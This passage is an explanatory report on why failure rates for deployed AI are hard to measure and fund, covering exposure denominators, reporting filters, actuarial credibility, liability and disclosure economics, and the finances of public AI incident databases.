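# Who pays to produce base-rate data on AI failures, and why

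## What does a failure rate for deployed AI require?

A failure rate, also called a base rate, is how often something goes wrong for a given amount of use, such as crashes per million miles, side effects per thousand patients or claims per insured car-year. The numerator is the number of failures of a defined kind, and the denominator is the exposure, which is the measured amount of use in which those failures could have occurred. For artificial intelligence (AI), the exposure might be chatbot conversations, decisions on job applications, miles driven or years of insurance cover.

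A failure rate divides the number of failures by the amount of use, but public data on AI mostly cover only the failures. Collections such as the AI Incident Database list cases gathered largely from the news, and seldom record how much people used the systems involved. *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* (Santoro, 2026) points out that if reported harms double in a year, the systems may be failing more often, reporting or detection may have improved, or use may have doubled. Driverless cars are an exception because regulators can count both crashes and miles, but nearly every other field lacks a measure of use.

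### What counts as a failure

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly caused harm. Its full definition, reprinted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), covers injury to people, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of rights, and damage to property, communities or the environment. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not, such as when a drafting tool invents a dosage and a pharmacist catches it. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) notes that near misses are worth recording because people can learn from them before anyone gets hurt.

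*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares the main definitions of an AI incident and finds that the AI Incident Database includes near harms, while the OECD's definition requires actual harm. Two companies with identical software could therefore publish very different failure rates if one counted every error that staff caught and the other counted only injuries.

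Sidhu and colleagues also leave open whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. Suppose a faulty update leads a benefits chatbot to give 3,000 people the wrong deadline. An engineer would count one fault, while an insurer may count 3,000 claims. Either count can work if the denominator matches it, which means dividing the 3,000 wrong answers by the number of conversations, or the one faulty update by the number of updates released.

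### Who would use a rate

Insurers have the most direct use for a failure rate. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) breaks an insurer's expected loss into the cost of an incident, its probability per unit of exposure, and the customer's total exposure. If a system fails 5 times in 100,000 uses and the average failure costs $2,000 (both figures invented), the expected loss is 10 cents a use, or $100,000 a year for a customer with a million uses, before the insurer adds its expenses and margin. The cost of an incident is easier to estimate than its probability because insurers can often use costs from ordinary business, which offers no similar substitute for the probability. For example, a chatbot that reproduces copyrighted text creates much the same legal bill as an employee who does so.

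A regulator needs the failure rate to choose a remedy. Limiting access might help if harm is growing because more people use a system, but if each use has become more dangerous, the fault lies in the system or its safeguards. In a negligence case, courts consider the likelihood of harm when deciding whether the defendant took reasonable care, and a known failure rate makes it harder for the defendant to claim the harm was unexpected. Most buyers are deployers, organisations that use an AI system in their own work or offer it to their customers. They would use the rate to compare rival products, or to compare a product with the staff and procedures it would replace.

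### How failures turn into reports

A count of reports mixes three quantities that Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, set out to separate. Written as an identity:

reported incidents = exposure × true failure rate × probability of being reported

An invented example shows how reports can double while the failure rate stays the same. In year one, a system has 10 million uses and 100 reported failures. If one failure in five is reported, the true number is 500, or 5 per 100,000 uses. In year two, the system has 40 million uses and 200 reported failures, but only one failure in ten is reported. The true number is then 2,000, which is again 5 per 100,000 uses.

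Adding the denominator alone would not have corrected the analyst's error. Reports fell from 1 to 0.5 per 100,000 uses, so the system would seem to have become twice as safe. Drug-safety specialists call this figure the reporting rate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, they usually calculate it by dividing reports by exposure estimated from sales or prescriptions. Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends are more trustworthy than absolute levels, because a stable bias cancels out when one year is compared with the next. This holds only if the probability of reporting stays constant, and in the example it halves.

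Epidemiologists sometimes estimate what share of cases a database contains by comparing it with a second list. If hospitals know of 50 cases and 10 of them also appear in a public database, the database probably contains about one in five of all cases. The method requires the two lists to be independent, and it is unreliable for harms that neither list is likely to contain.

### Six steps from harm to record

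Mengesha and colleagues describe six filters that a harm must pass through before it appears in a public database: detection, attribution, recording, disclosure, capture and scope.

Calculating a failure rate first requires detecting failures, and sudden harms are easier to detect than gradual ones. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, lists dependency and subtle persuasion among the harms that rarely produce a single reportable event. Automated monitoring only partly solves this problem. In a study of generative-AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. Extra scrutiny has the opposite effect, raising the number of failures found. Doctors who know that a Parkinson's drug can cause swelling find more heart failure in patients who take it because they look harder for it.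 Publicity about a chatbot may likewise lead people to look harder for its failures and report more of them.

Somebody then has to attribute the harm to AI, so the count misses cases in which the victim never sees the system. For example, a credit-scoring model may penalise applicants from certain postcodes for years, and the lender may replace it before anyone notices the pattern.

Regulated sectors that already keep files are more likely to record failures, but even their records can omit the AI's role. Santoro notes that most electronic health records do not flag diagnoses or treatment recommendations informed by AI, so a hospital may record an injury without linking it to the AI.

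The holder of a record must be both willing and free to share it. Some companies stay quiet because they fear lawsuits or embarrassment. Privacy law can stop a company that is willing. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), notes that activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent.

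Capture, the step at which a database picks up the report, skews the record towards English-language news, consumer products and victims with the means to be heard. Scope comes last. Databases define incidents differently, so one may include a near miss that another excludes.

The losses multiply, so if each of the six filters let through 70% of the harms that reached it, only about 12% would reach the database. Some harms are also counted more than once, because repositories may log related events separately. The "probability" in the identity then becomes an average number of reports per failure. Databases typically file incidents by report date, which, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026), can lag the event by days to months. When use is growing fast, dividing this year's reports by this year's use makes the system look safer than it is, because some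 of those reports are of last year's failures, when use was lower.

### The choice of denominator

Even a perfect count of harms yields no single rate. Santoro sets out three candidate denominators for medical AI: the model output (every prediction or risk score, seen by a clinician or not), the AI-assisted decision (a recommendation to which a clinician responds) and the patient encounter in which an AI system was active at all. Suppose a hospital finds 10 harms in a year:

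| Denominator | Invented yearly count | Rate for 10 harms | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model output | 2,000,000 | 1 per 200,000 | One stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, and current records cannot trace a harm to one of them |
| AI-assisted decision | 40,000 | 1 per 4,000 | Countable in principle, but most health records do not flag such decisions |
| Patient encounter | 10,000 | 1 per 1,000 | Easiest to approximate, but gives trivial and decisive uses of AI equal weight |

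All three rates are correct. A vendor would presumably prefer the first, and could improve it by having the software issue more routine scores, without making any patient safer. The rate per patient encounter is closer to what a patient or a malpractice insurer cares about. The rate per AI-assisted decision seems the best compromise for most purposes, because these decisions are where the software can change what a clinician does, and better logging would make them countable.

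For some other uses of AI, such as hiring, the natural unit is clear but nobody collects the data. An estimated 99% of Fortune 500 companies use applicant tracking systems, according to a Harvard Business School report that Santoro cites, but a failure rate would require the number of hiring decisions that AI shaped. Employers do not have to disclose that number, and vendors do not report it.

### A rate does not prove causation

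Suppose 200 of 10,000 patients whose doctors consulted an AI tool suffer a complication. This 2% rate alone doesn't show whether the tool harmed anyone. If the rate is the same among similar patients treated without the tool, the tool probably made no difference on balance. If their rate is only 1.2%, the tool may account for 80 of the 200 cases.

The comparison depends heavily on how similar the cases are. Doctors who consult the tool mainly on difficult cases will see more complications even if the tool is harmless. Drug researchers face the same problem when a patient takes a painkiller for chest pain and then has a heart attack. The pain was an early symptom of the attack, but the painkiller gets blamed. Santoro therefore treats causation as a separate problem that requires a controlled comparison with unassisted care.

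Comparisons between products also need matching conditions. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of driverless cars. Their operators choose different routes and environments, so a lower event rate may reflect easier driving.

The evidence needed depends on who will use it. An insurer can price a policy from the frequency of paid claims without running a clinical trial. A regulator who wants to withdraw a product needs evidence that it causes harm. A court must decide what happened to a particular claimant, which an average cannot establish.

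### How much data a rate needs

If a system's true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent uses is (1 − p)ⁿ. When no failures have been seen, setting that chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the rate of roughly 3/n. A hospital that has watched 1,000 AI-assisted decisions without a failure can therefore rule out only rates above about 3 in 1,000. To rule out rates above 5 per 100,000, the figure in the earlier example, it would need about 60,000 uses without a failure.

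Measuring a failure rate takes far more data than setting an upper bound on it. Actuaries have a classical standard, "full credibility", for when an insurer has enough claims to rely on its own data alone. The Society of Actuaries (2019) derives it by requiring a 90% probability that the observed rate lies within 5% of the true one. If claims arrive independently, their number follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its mean. When the expected number of claims, m, is large, this distribution is approximately normal, so about 90% of outcomes lie within 1.645 standard deviations of the mean. Setting 1.645 × √m equal to 0.05 × m gives m = (1.645 / 0.05)², or about 1,082 claims. At 5 failures per 100,000 uses, observing that many AI failures would take about 21.6 million uses, even if every failure were recorded. If only one failure in five were reported,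 collecting 1,082 reports would take about 108 million uses, and the reports would still measure only the rate of reported failures.

The 5% margin is a convention, and a looser one needs far less data. By the same formula, an estimate within 20% needs about 68 failures, or 1.4 million uses, which might be enough for a regulator who only wants to know whether a rate has doubled. Insurers with few claims also blend their own rate with a prior rate from a comparable business. With 270 claims, the usual square-root rule gives the insurer's own experience a weight of √(270/1,082), about one half, and the prior gets the rest. A suitable prior is hard to find for AI, and the Society of Actuaries warns that a badly matched one can make the estimate worse.

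Other features of AI raise the requirement. The Poisson formula assumes that failures are independent, but when thousands of customers run the same model, one flaw can affect them all at once. *Chapter 9 Experience Rating Using Credibility Theory*, from an open actuarial textbook, multiplies the required number of claims by the ratio of the variance of the claim count to its mean. If clustering makes that ratio 2, the insurer needs 2,164 claims and about 43 million uses. Estimating total cost is harder still, because a few very large losses can dominate the average.

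### What it costs to produce one

Logging use is the first expense and the hardest to postpone. Lin and colleagues warn that information about exposure may be unrecoverable if it isn't collected from the start. Different organizations also hold different parts of the data. A developer, the company that builds a model or system, may see the model's outputs but not what a hospital did with them, while the hospital may know the outcome but nothing about the model's internals. Combining their logs takes engineering, storage, and legal work to protect the people whose conversations are recorded.

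Finding harms costs more than waiting for complaints because it requires running automated monitors, following up a sample of users, and paying people to read the alerts, most of which may be false alarms. Agreeing on definitions takes time rather than equipment. NIST held three workshops in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and participants told Rao and colleagues that it was often unclear what to monitor or how. Somebody must then check the reports, remove duplicates, and judge whether AI played any part. The NIST report lists money, computing power, qualified staff and administrative burden among the barriers to monitoring in general, but gives no cost estimates for any of them.

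The last cost, which recurs with every release, is keeping the record current. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* predicts that actuarial tables for AI will go out of date quickly. At the year-one volume of 10 million uses, the invented system would need more than two years to produce its 1,082 failures; at 40 million uses a year, it would need about six and a half months. A developer that replaces the model before then never obtains a fully credible rate for any version, and whoever keeps the statistics has to judge how much the old version's failures reveal about the new one.

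## Why might no one pay for data that many could use?

Whoever collects failure data bears the full cost, but everyone who can read the results benefits. A published failure rate is close to what economists call a public good, something that many people can use at once and that its producer cannot easily withhold from those who haven't paid. One insurer can look up the rate without making it less useful to the next. People who use a public good without helping to pay for it are free riding, and if enough people expect to do so, perhaps no one will produce it.

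Organisations that specialise in risk information, such as the publisher of *Consumer Reports*, may earn too little from selling it to work on the scale society would want, partly because buyers can pass on what they learn (Shavell 2002, *Economic Analysis of Accident Law*). A producer can sometimes reduce this problem by restricting access to paying members, which makes the data a club good. Detailed records are easier to restrict than a headline rate, because anyone can repeat a single number, while an insurer that wants to charge hospitals and law firms different prices needs the thousands of rows behind it.

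### An invented data pool

In a data pool, competitors give records to a common body and receive combined statistics. Suppose a pool costs $12 million a year to run and is worth $3 million a year to each of ten insurers. Together, the insurers would gain $18 million a year after costs. But none would fund it alone, because it would spend $12 million to gain $3 million. If all ten share the cost equally, each pays $1.2 million and comes out $1.8 million ahead.

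Now suppose outsiders can read the results for free. An insurer that stays out while the other nine go ahead gets the full $3 million benefit without paying, so it prefers to stay out, and all ten can reason the same way. The pool could shrink to five members, who would each pay $2.4 million and still gain $600,000. But any one of the five would do better by leaving, since the other four could still just cover the cost at $3 million each. Those four would gain nothing, and the pool would end if one more left.

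The insurers could agree to go ahead only if all ten sign. An insurer that refused would then gain nothing, provided the others would cancel. But the other nine would each gain about $1.67 million by going ahead without it, so it has some reason to doubt that they would cancel.

Excluding outsiders prevents free riding, but members still have to contribute records as well as money. Suppose keeping its claims data private is worth $4 million a year to one insurer, because the data lets it price risks more accurately than its rivals can. Joining gives it statistics worth $3 million but costs it $1.2 million in fees and $4 million in lost advantage, a net loss of $2.2 million. The other nine members could cover that loss for about $244,000 each. But if five of the ten wanted the same compensation, they would need $11 million in total, and the other five gain only $9 million from the pool.

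The insurer with the best data probably gains least from joining a data pool. Under the actuarial standard of 1,082 claims, an insurer with 110 claims can give its own experience a weight of only about one third, while ten such insurers together would have enough claims to rely on fully. An insurer that already has 1,100 claims can rely on its own experience without the others, though they could use its records. Some of its $4 million advantage also comes at its rivals' expense, since it wins the good customers they have overcharged. A pool can therefore benefit society even when the insurers whose data it most needs would lose by joining.

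### When measuring one's own failures pays

A company can count its own failures without joining a shared effort. If it finds and fixes a fault, it avoids harm that would have led to compensation, refunds or lost customers. A low failure rate also reassures buyers. Businesses are more likely than consumers to reward it because, as Shavell notes, they buy repeatedly and in quantity and tend to know more about the risks. But they have to believe the figure. Outside evaluators can help, although *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) points out that evaluators may face conflicts of interest when they sell services to the developers they assess.

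Measuring also creates liabilities. A company that knows its product's failure rate can less easily plead ignorance in court. The rate may leak and bring bad publicity, and the company may then have to repair the product, warn its users or withdraw it. Even starting to investigate can be risky. Shavell describes a firm that had a chance to develop a safer product and expects no court to learn of that chance. Once it begins to investigate, its own files become evidence that the chance existed.

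The company's calculation is roughly:

value of measuring = harm avoided at its own expense + sales gained from reassurance − cost of measuring − cost of legal notice, publicity and repairs

Harm to other people enters this sum only if the law or the market makes the company pay for it.

### How liability rules change the value of knowing

Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) compares how the two rules affect a company's decision to learn about a danger. Shavell's model assumes that companies care only about their average costs and have no insurance, and that courts make no mistakes. *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk* (Bajtelsmit and Thistle, 2014)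 sets out and extends this model.

An invented example shows how the rules differ. A company uses an AI tool whose failure would do either $2 million or $18 million of harm, and as far as the company knows, the two are equally likely. The chance of a failure is 10% a year, and a precaution costing $600,000 would halve it. The precaution would prevent $900,000 of expected harm if the higher figure is right, but only $100,000 if the lower one is. Without knowing which is right, the company would sensibly skip the precaution, because the average of the two, $500,000, is less than it costs. A study that reveals the right figure is worth $150,000, because there is a 50% chance that it leads the company to take the precaution and save $300,000 on balance.

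| Rule | Company's expected cost if ignorant | Expected cost if informed | Value of learning to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | $1,000,000 | $850,000 | +$150,000 |
| Negligence, judged by what the company knew | $0 | $300,000 | −$300,000 |
| Negligence, judged by the true danger | $600,000 | $300,000 | +$300,000 |
| Negligence, with ignorance itself a fault | $1,000,000 | $300,000 | +$700,000 |

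Under strict liability, the company bears every cost, so it makes the right decision and buys the study whenever the price is below $150,000. If a court asks only whether the company acted sensibly on what it knew, a company without the study owes nothing. A company that buys the study has a 50% chance of having to spend $600,000 on the precaution, so it would pay up to $300,000 to avoid learning the result.

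If courts judge negligence by the true danger, a company that doesn't know the danger takes the precaution just in case, and learning the truth saves it more than the study is worth to society. Kaplow and Shavell argued in another 1992 article that a negligence rule can lead companies to investigate too much in this way. Companies have the strongest incentive to investigate when courts treat ignorance itself as negligent, but this becomes wasteful if courts demand studies that cost more than they are worth. Shavell therefore concluded that whether companies learn the right amount under negligence depends on the details of the rule.

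Bajtelsmit and Thistle object that most companies have liability insurance and many dislike risk. In the example, a company that skips the study and has full insurance at a fair price faces a certain cost of $1 million. If it does the study, its total cost becomes either $200,000 or $1.5 million, for an average of $850,000, but a cautious company may prefer the certain $1 million. Economists call this gamble classification risk. When it outweighs the savings from better precautions, the company is better off without the study, even under strict liability.

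As a remedy, the same article suggests that an insurer could charge every informed client $850,000 and refund the $600,000 cost of the precaution to those who turn out to need it, so that a bad result would cost them nothing extra. The insurer would have to check what precautions each client has taken. The objection may matter less for big companies. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), written by an employee of an AI insurance company, treats firms as typically risk-neutral.

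These models mostly concern how bad a failure would be, not how often failures happen. Bajtelsmit and Thistle studied frequency in an earlier article. They found that learning about risks could hurt a client if insurers could tell which clients had investigated, but benefited the client if insurers couldn't tell.

### Why compulsory disclosure can reduce testing

Polinsky and Shavell (2012), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, show how ordering companies to publish whatever failure rates they have could leave fewer rates to publish. In their basic model, firms are not liable for harm, and each can pay to learn how harmful its product is. Buyers know the average harm across all products but can't tell which firms have tested. A firm that publishes a result can prove it is true, and a government that requires disclosure has at least some chance of discovering which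 firms have results.

When disclosure is voluntary, firms publish good results and withhold bad ones. In this model, buyers can't assume that a silent firm has bad results, because it may not have tested at all. If they could, nearly every firm would have a reason to publish.

Suppose a product's expected harm is equally likely to be $2 or $6 a unit, and the firm's profit in millions of dollars is (10 − h)²/4, where h is the harm buyers expect. (A straight-line demand curve produces a formula of this shape.) The firm earns $16 million if buyers know the harm is low, $4 million if they know it is high, and $9 million if they assume the average of $4.

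If the law compels disclosure, a firm that tests earns $10 million on average and one that doesn't earns $9 million, so testing is worth $1 million. If disclosure is voluntary and half the firms test, the silent firms are the untested half plus the quarter that tested and got bad results. Buyers then expect about $4.67 of harm from a silent firm, and it earns $7.1 million. A firm that tests earns either $16 million or $7.1 million, which makes testing worth about $4.4 million. Testing is worth more when disclosure is voluntary because a firm can hide bad results, and because an untested firm earns less when buyers suspect it of hiding them.

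Polinsky and Shavell conclude that either compulsory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. In this example, testing has a social value of $2 million, but with a straight-line demand curve, a firm that must disclose its results gains only half of that. It would therefore skip a $1.5 million test that is worth running. Under voluntary disclosure, the firm would run that test but withhold half the results. It would also run a $4 million test, which costs twice its social value.

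Liability changes the result only if it is strict. Companies that meet the standard of care under negligence pay no damages, so their incentives don't change. Under strict liability, buyers expect full compensation and ignore the risk when deciding what to buy, so the two disclosure rules have the same effect.

Governments could require companies to collect data as well as publish it. Polinsky and Shavell accept that compulsory disclosure would be best if a government could perfectly control testing, but they doubt that regulators know enough to do so. US rules, for example, require bicycle makers to test brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one. Their worry is weaker where the data already exist. A company that must keep usage logs for billing or security is unlikely to stop keeping them because it must also publish totals from them.

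The economic model also excludes free riding, because it assumes that every firm has a different product and that one firm's result reveals nothing about another's. But many deployers of AI build on the same few AI models. If a bank pays to measure how often an AI model misreads contracts, it learns something useful to every rival that uses the same one. The bank therefore has less reason to pay than the economic model implies.

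### Strategic ignorance

Wagner (1997), in *Choosing Ignorance in the Manufacture of Toxic Products*, argues that American courts reward manufacturers for not knowing whether their products are harmful. Someone who blames a chemical for a cancer that appeared decades later must produce research showing that the chemical causes such cancers. The manufacturer is best placed to do that research. If it does none, it can generally avoid liability, because plaintiffs and government programmes are unlikely to do the research instead. If it does test, it may find a hazard and so give plaintiffs their evidence, and even exemplary testing does not reliably protect it from lawsuits.

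Wagner reported that no toxicity research was available for more than 80% of chemicals in commerce. Her theory would predict this, but we would expect the same if testing were expensive and customers didn't pay for it. She holds the liability rules only partly responsible.

Wagner's criticism applies only to ignorance that reasonable research could cure, and some questions are beyond any practical experiment. To show with 95% confidence that a chemical causes cancer in fewer than one animal in a million, researchers would have to expose three million animals (by the 3/n rule) and keep three million more for comparison. She also limits the argument to harms that emerge slowly and have many possible causes. When an injury appears at once, the victim can usually trace it without the manufacturer's help. Among AI harms, the argument therefore applies much better to biased credit scoring or a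 user's growing dependence on a chatbot than to a driverless-car crash.

Wagner proposed letting plaintiffs sue without first proving causation. They would have to show that the manufacturer had not done minimal testing, that their exposure to the product was foreseeable, and that it might have caused their serious illness. The manufacturer could avoid liability by proving that the product was harmless or could not have caused the illness. A company that had tested its product comprehensively and found it safe would be immune.

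In *Causation in Government Regulation and Toxic Torts* (1998), Pierce agreed with Wagner about the incentive but rejected the proposed remedy. He argued that courts are no better at judging whether a company tested enough than at judging what caused a cancer. The cheapest useful toxicity test cost under $10,000, the tests required under the main US chemicals law might cost $300,000 to $700,000, and bringing a new drug to approval cost an estimated $231 million, including research and development. A jury could find almost any amount of testing in that range inadequate. Pierce imagined a cancer patient suing the makers of his morning coffee and orange juice, both of which contain substances that cause cancer in rodents, and thought the companies would have little chance of winning.

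His objection applies to AI as long as nobody has agreed what counts as adequate measurement. A court could not easily decide whether a hospital should have sampled 1,000 AI-assisted decisions or 60,000. The objection would be weaker if a regulator or standards body had set the number in advance. Wagner (2022) has since returned to the idea in *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm*, arguing that liability should make companies rigorously investigate what they have deliberately left unknown.

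The problem can affect public research too. The Center for Effective Government's *Lacking the Information We Need to Protect the Public* summarizes Wagner's 2004 argument that when the stakes are high, companies also spend money to discredit public studies that suggest their activities are harmful.

### Harms to outsiders and harms too large to pay for

Customers will pay for evidence that a product is safe for them, but they have less reason to pay for evidence that it is safe for other people. An employer buying software to screen job applications may want to know how often it misses good candidates, but the people it wrongly rejects are not the vendor's customers. Unless those people can discover that they have grounds to sue, and can then do so, their losses give neither the vendor nor the employer a reason to count the wrongful rejections.

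A company also has little reason to investigate losses larger than it could pay. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. Suppose the company in the liability example has only $5 million. Under strict liability, a failure that does $18 million of harm costs it $5 million, so halving the 10% chance of failure saves it at most $250,000. It would not spend $600,000 on the precaution whatever the study found, so the study is worth nothing to it. The company would need more than $12 million for the study to have any value to it.

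Shavell notes that even large companies may be unable to pay for all the harm they cause if an accident could injure many people at once, and that companies can make this problem worse by moving assets into a separate firm. The problem most weakens precautions that would prevent only extreme losses. Small AI vendors could therefore owe more than they can pay after one bad failure, while the richest developers would reach that point only in a catastrophe.

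Trout finds further problems among frontier AI developers, the companies building the most advanced models. Safety research has high upfront costs, rivals benefit from its findings, and competition for market share draws money away from it. A disaster at one developer would also damage the reputation of all of them. Developers therefore share an interest in learning from each other's failures, but each also has a reason not to be the first to publish an alarming failure rate.

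### Predictions for each actor

If this reasoning is right, most actors should want other people's failure data more than they want to share their own. The table gives predictions, not findings. Evidence against them would include a developer that regularly published unfavourable failure rates without being legally required to, or an insurer that gave its rivals a large set of AI claims without compensation.

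| Actor | Likely benefit | Likely cost | Preferred degree of sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer with many AI claims | Sharper prices, mostly from its own records | Loss of its advantage over rivals | Little, unless rivals compensate it |
| Insurer with few AI claims | A rate it could not calculate alone | Membership fees and staff time | A members' pool, or free access to published results |
| Developer | Fewer failures, and reassured buyers if the rate is low | Evidence for claimants, bad publicity, repairs, help to rivals | Good results public, bad results private |
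| Deployer | Better choice of products and stronger bargaining with vendors | Logging, and legal notice of its own failures | Vendors' rates public, its own confidential |
| Claimant | Proof that the harm was foreseeable or that the system caused it | Lawyers' and experts' fees | Enough to win or settle one case |
| Defendant | Evidence of reasonable care if the rate is low | Help to future claimants if the rate is high | Confidential settlements and sealed records |
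| Government | Better-aimed rules and earlier warnings | Budget, staff and industry opposition | Public totals, with company records confidential |
| Researcher | Publications and reputation | Time, and the difficulty of getting access | Open data after publication, with little appetite for yearly upkeep |

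## What do public incident databases contain, and who funds them?

Some organisations do collect AI failures and give the results away. A nonprofit, an intergovernmental body, a grassroots project, a university group and a software company each run a public database, but none of the five measures how much people used the systems involved. Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, compare their own database with the other four, which differ in what they count:

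| Database | Source material | What one entry represents | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Public reports, mostly news, that anyone can submit and editors review | An incident, linked to every report of it | Responsible AI Collaborative, a US nonprofit |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | News stories, grouped into clusters | An incident, or a hazard that could lead to one | OECD, which its member governments fund |
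| AIAAIC Repository | Public sources, selected by hand | An incident or controversy involving AI, algorithms or automation | AIAAIC, a grassroots project |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | The AI Incident Database's reports | An incident that language models have reclassified | MIT FutureTech, a research group |
| Agent Incident Registry | Security advisories, research, news, court records and other databases | A disclosed event, campaign or vulnerability involving an AI agent | Researchers at Anaconda, a software company |

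Sean McGregor, a machine-learning researcher, started the AI Incident Database in 2018 as a spreadsheet. By October 2025 it held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gives a total of 6,173 reports in May 2026.

The OECD's monitor has thousands of entries, but it is hard to count events from them. Mengesha and colleagues searched it for US cases in 2025 in which a chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 77 matching entries, but only three individual cases after removing duplicates and general articles.

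The Agent Incident Registry covers AI agents, systems that take actions such as running code or sending email. Kumar and colleagues found 602 candidates and merged the duplicates, leaving 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. Only 184 of these involved harm. Most of the others are weaknesses that researchers demonstrated before they caused harm.

The MIT tracker adds categories and severity ratings rather than new incidents. *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (MIT AI Risk Initiative, 2026) reports a pilot study in which two experts independently rated ten incidents. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Four of the eight language models tested did worse than chance at assigning risk levels under the EU's AI Act. After the researchers rewrote the instructions, the best model matched the experts, but it was tested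 on the same ten incidents used to improve those instructions.

Comparing these databases would not reliably show how many failures they miss, because they are not independent. The MIT tracker reuses the AI Incident Database, the Agent Incident Registry draws on other incident databases, and most of these databases rely on the same news coverage.

### The AI Incident Database's finances

The AI Incident Database has become more expensive to run as it has become more popular (McGregor 2026, *Funding the AIID*). It had more than 400,000 active users in 2025. That November, visitors transferred enough data to download the whole database nearly 80,000 times. In December, traffic exceeded what the servers could handle for free, and hosting costs jumped. McGregor wonders whether AI agents caused some of the traffic. Unlike a textbook public good, a website costs more to supply as its audience grows.

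The parent body's accounts do not show what the database costs. Cause IQ's *Responsible AI Collaborative*, a profile compiled from US tax filings, lists no revenue, spending, assets or employees for 2023. This is because a fiscal sponsor, the Players Philanthropy Fund, reports all the expenses, according to a description reproduced by Granted AI, a grants directory. A fiscal sponsor is a charity that receives and spends money on behalf of a smaller project.

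Two foundation grants to the AI Incident Database are public. The Waking Up Foundation gave $550,000, which Granted AI dates to 2022, and Open Philanthropy recommended $100,000. The database also receives help in kind from the Digital Safety Research Institute, part of the safety-science organisation UL Research Institutes. The database's *Researching AI Incidents to Build a Safer Future* (2024) announced the partnership in February 2024, and its *About* page credits the institute with "substantial support" and lists four of the institute's engineers.

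Editing depends heavily on one person. The same page lists 902 new incidents from the lead editor, Daniel Atherton, and 93 from the next named contributor. If Atherton had less time, the count could fall for that reason alone.

McGregor doubts that philanthropy is well suited to funding maintenance, though he invites funders to prove him wrong. He would rather find sponsors in the governance, risk and compliance industry, which sells companies software and advice for managing legal and operational risks. Some companies already pay Google to reach the database's readers. When McGregor searched for the database's web address, advertisements filled the first page of results.

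In January 2026 the Responsible AI Collaborative began a one-year sponsorship trial with a small group of safety and compliance organisations. The lead sponsor is Trustible, which sells AI governance software (Trustible, 2026). Its customers can read the database's reports in that software and receive alerts about models or vendors they use. The announcement did not include the amount. The trial should end around January 2027, and neither party appears to have published a result yet.

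### Why funders prefer new projects

Researchers who build or analyse these databases gain publications and influence. On its *About Us* page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative counts more than 360 citations of its work and more than 50 presentations and other engagements, including talks at NIST and the SEC, a US financial regulator. Anaconda's researchers also get realistic examples for testing AI agents, which are useful to Anaconda because it sells agent-security products.

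Foundations pay for evidence about risks they already care about. Open Philanthropy, for example, made its grant under its programme on potential risks from advanced AI. International bodies have a different reason, which is that governments can compare their incident reports only if they agree on what to report. *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026) reports that the OECD's common reporting framework led two standards bodies, ETSI and ISO, to start work on incident standards. An organisation that writes the definitions early can influence for years how others collect data.

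Upkeep offers funders fewer of these rewards. A foundation can point to a new study as a finished product, but it must decide every year whether to keep paying an editor's salary. People can also use an existing database without helping to fund it. When Mengesha and colleagues surveyed 44 AI risk and safety professionals about their monitoring method, 80% said they would apply it themselves, and 95% said they would use other people's results if the methods were sound. Neither answer shows that they would help pay for those results.

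The MIT pilot study fits this pattern because it was a defined project that relied on incident reports someone else had to keep collecting. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supported one researcher's work on it through the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative. But the evidence is mixed. Both public grants to the AI Incident Database were explicitly for maintaining it, so foundations evidently will pay for upkeep sometimes, though the database lacks an income it can count on every year.

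### What sponsors could change

Trustible promises to have no say in which incidents the database accepts or how editors evaluate them. Its co-founder Andrew Gamino-Cheong argues that the database is credible because it has kept editorial control in-house. But McGregor offers sponsors "direct input into the development of the database" and early access to data. These promises are compatible if sponsors advise only on software, but harder to reconcile if they also advise on categories, because categories determine what users can count. A company that sells tools for monitoring chatbots, for example, would benefit from detailed statistics on chatbot failures.

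Sponsors might also dislike seeing their customers named in incidents. Even if no sponsor asks for a deletion, an editor who knows that one company provides most of the funding may hesitate to publish such incidents. There is no sign that this has happened. Having several sponsors of similar size would reduce the risk, as would publishing what each one pays.

Another problem with sponsorship is that compliance firms have a good reason to pay for more incident reports, but less reason to pay for measuring exposure, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. In Trustible's announcement, McGregor says that linking advice to real incidents helps explain why companies should spend money on AI governance. Vivid examples justify that spending well, but a failure rate might not, particularly if it turned out to be low or falling.

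The Agent Incident Registry has a more direct conflict of interest. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer's products are relevant to how they collected and labelled the data. They plan a correction process independent of the employer, but it was not yet operating when they closed the data set in September 2026.

### Attempts to turn counts into rates

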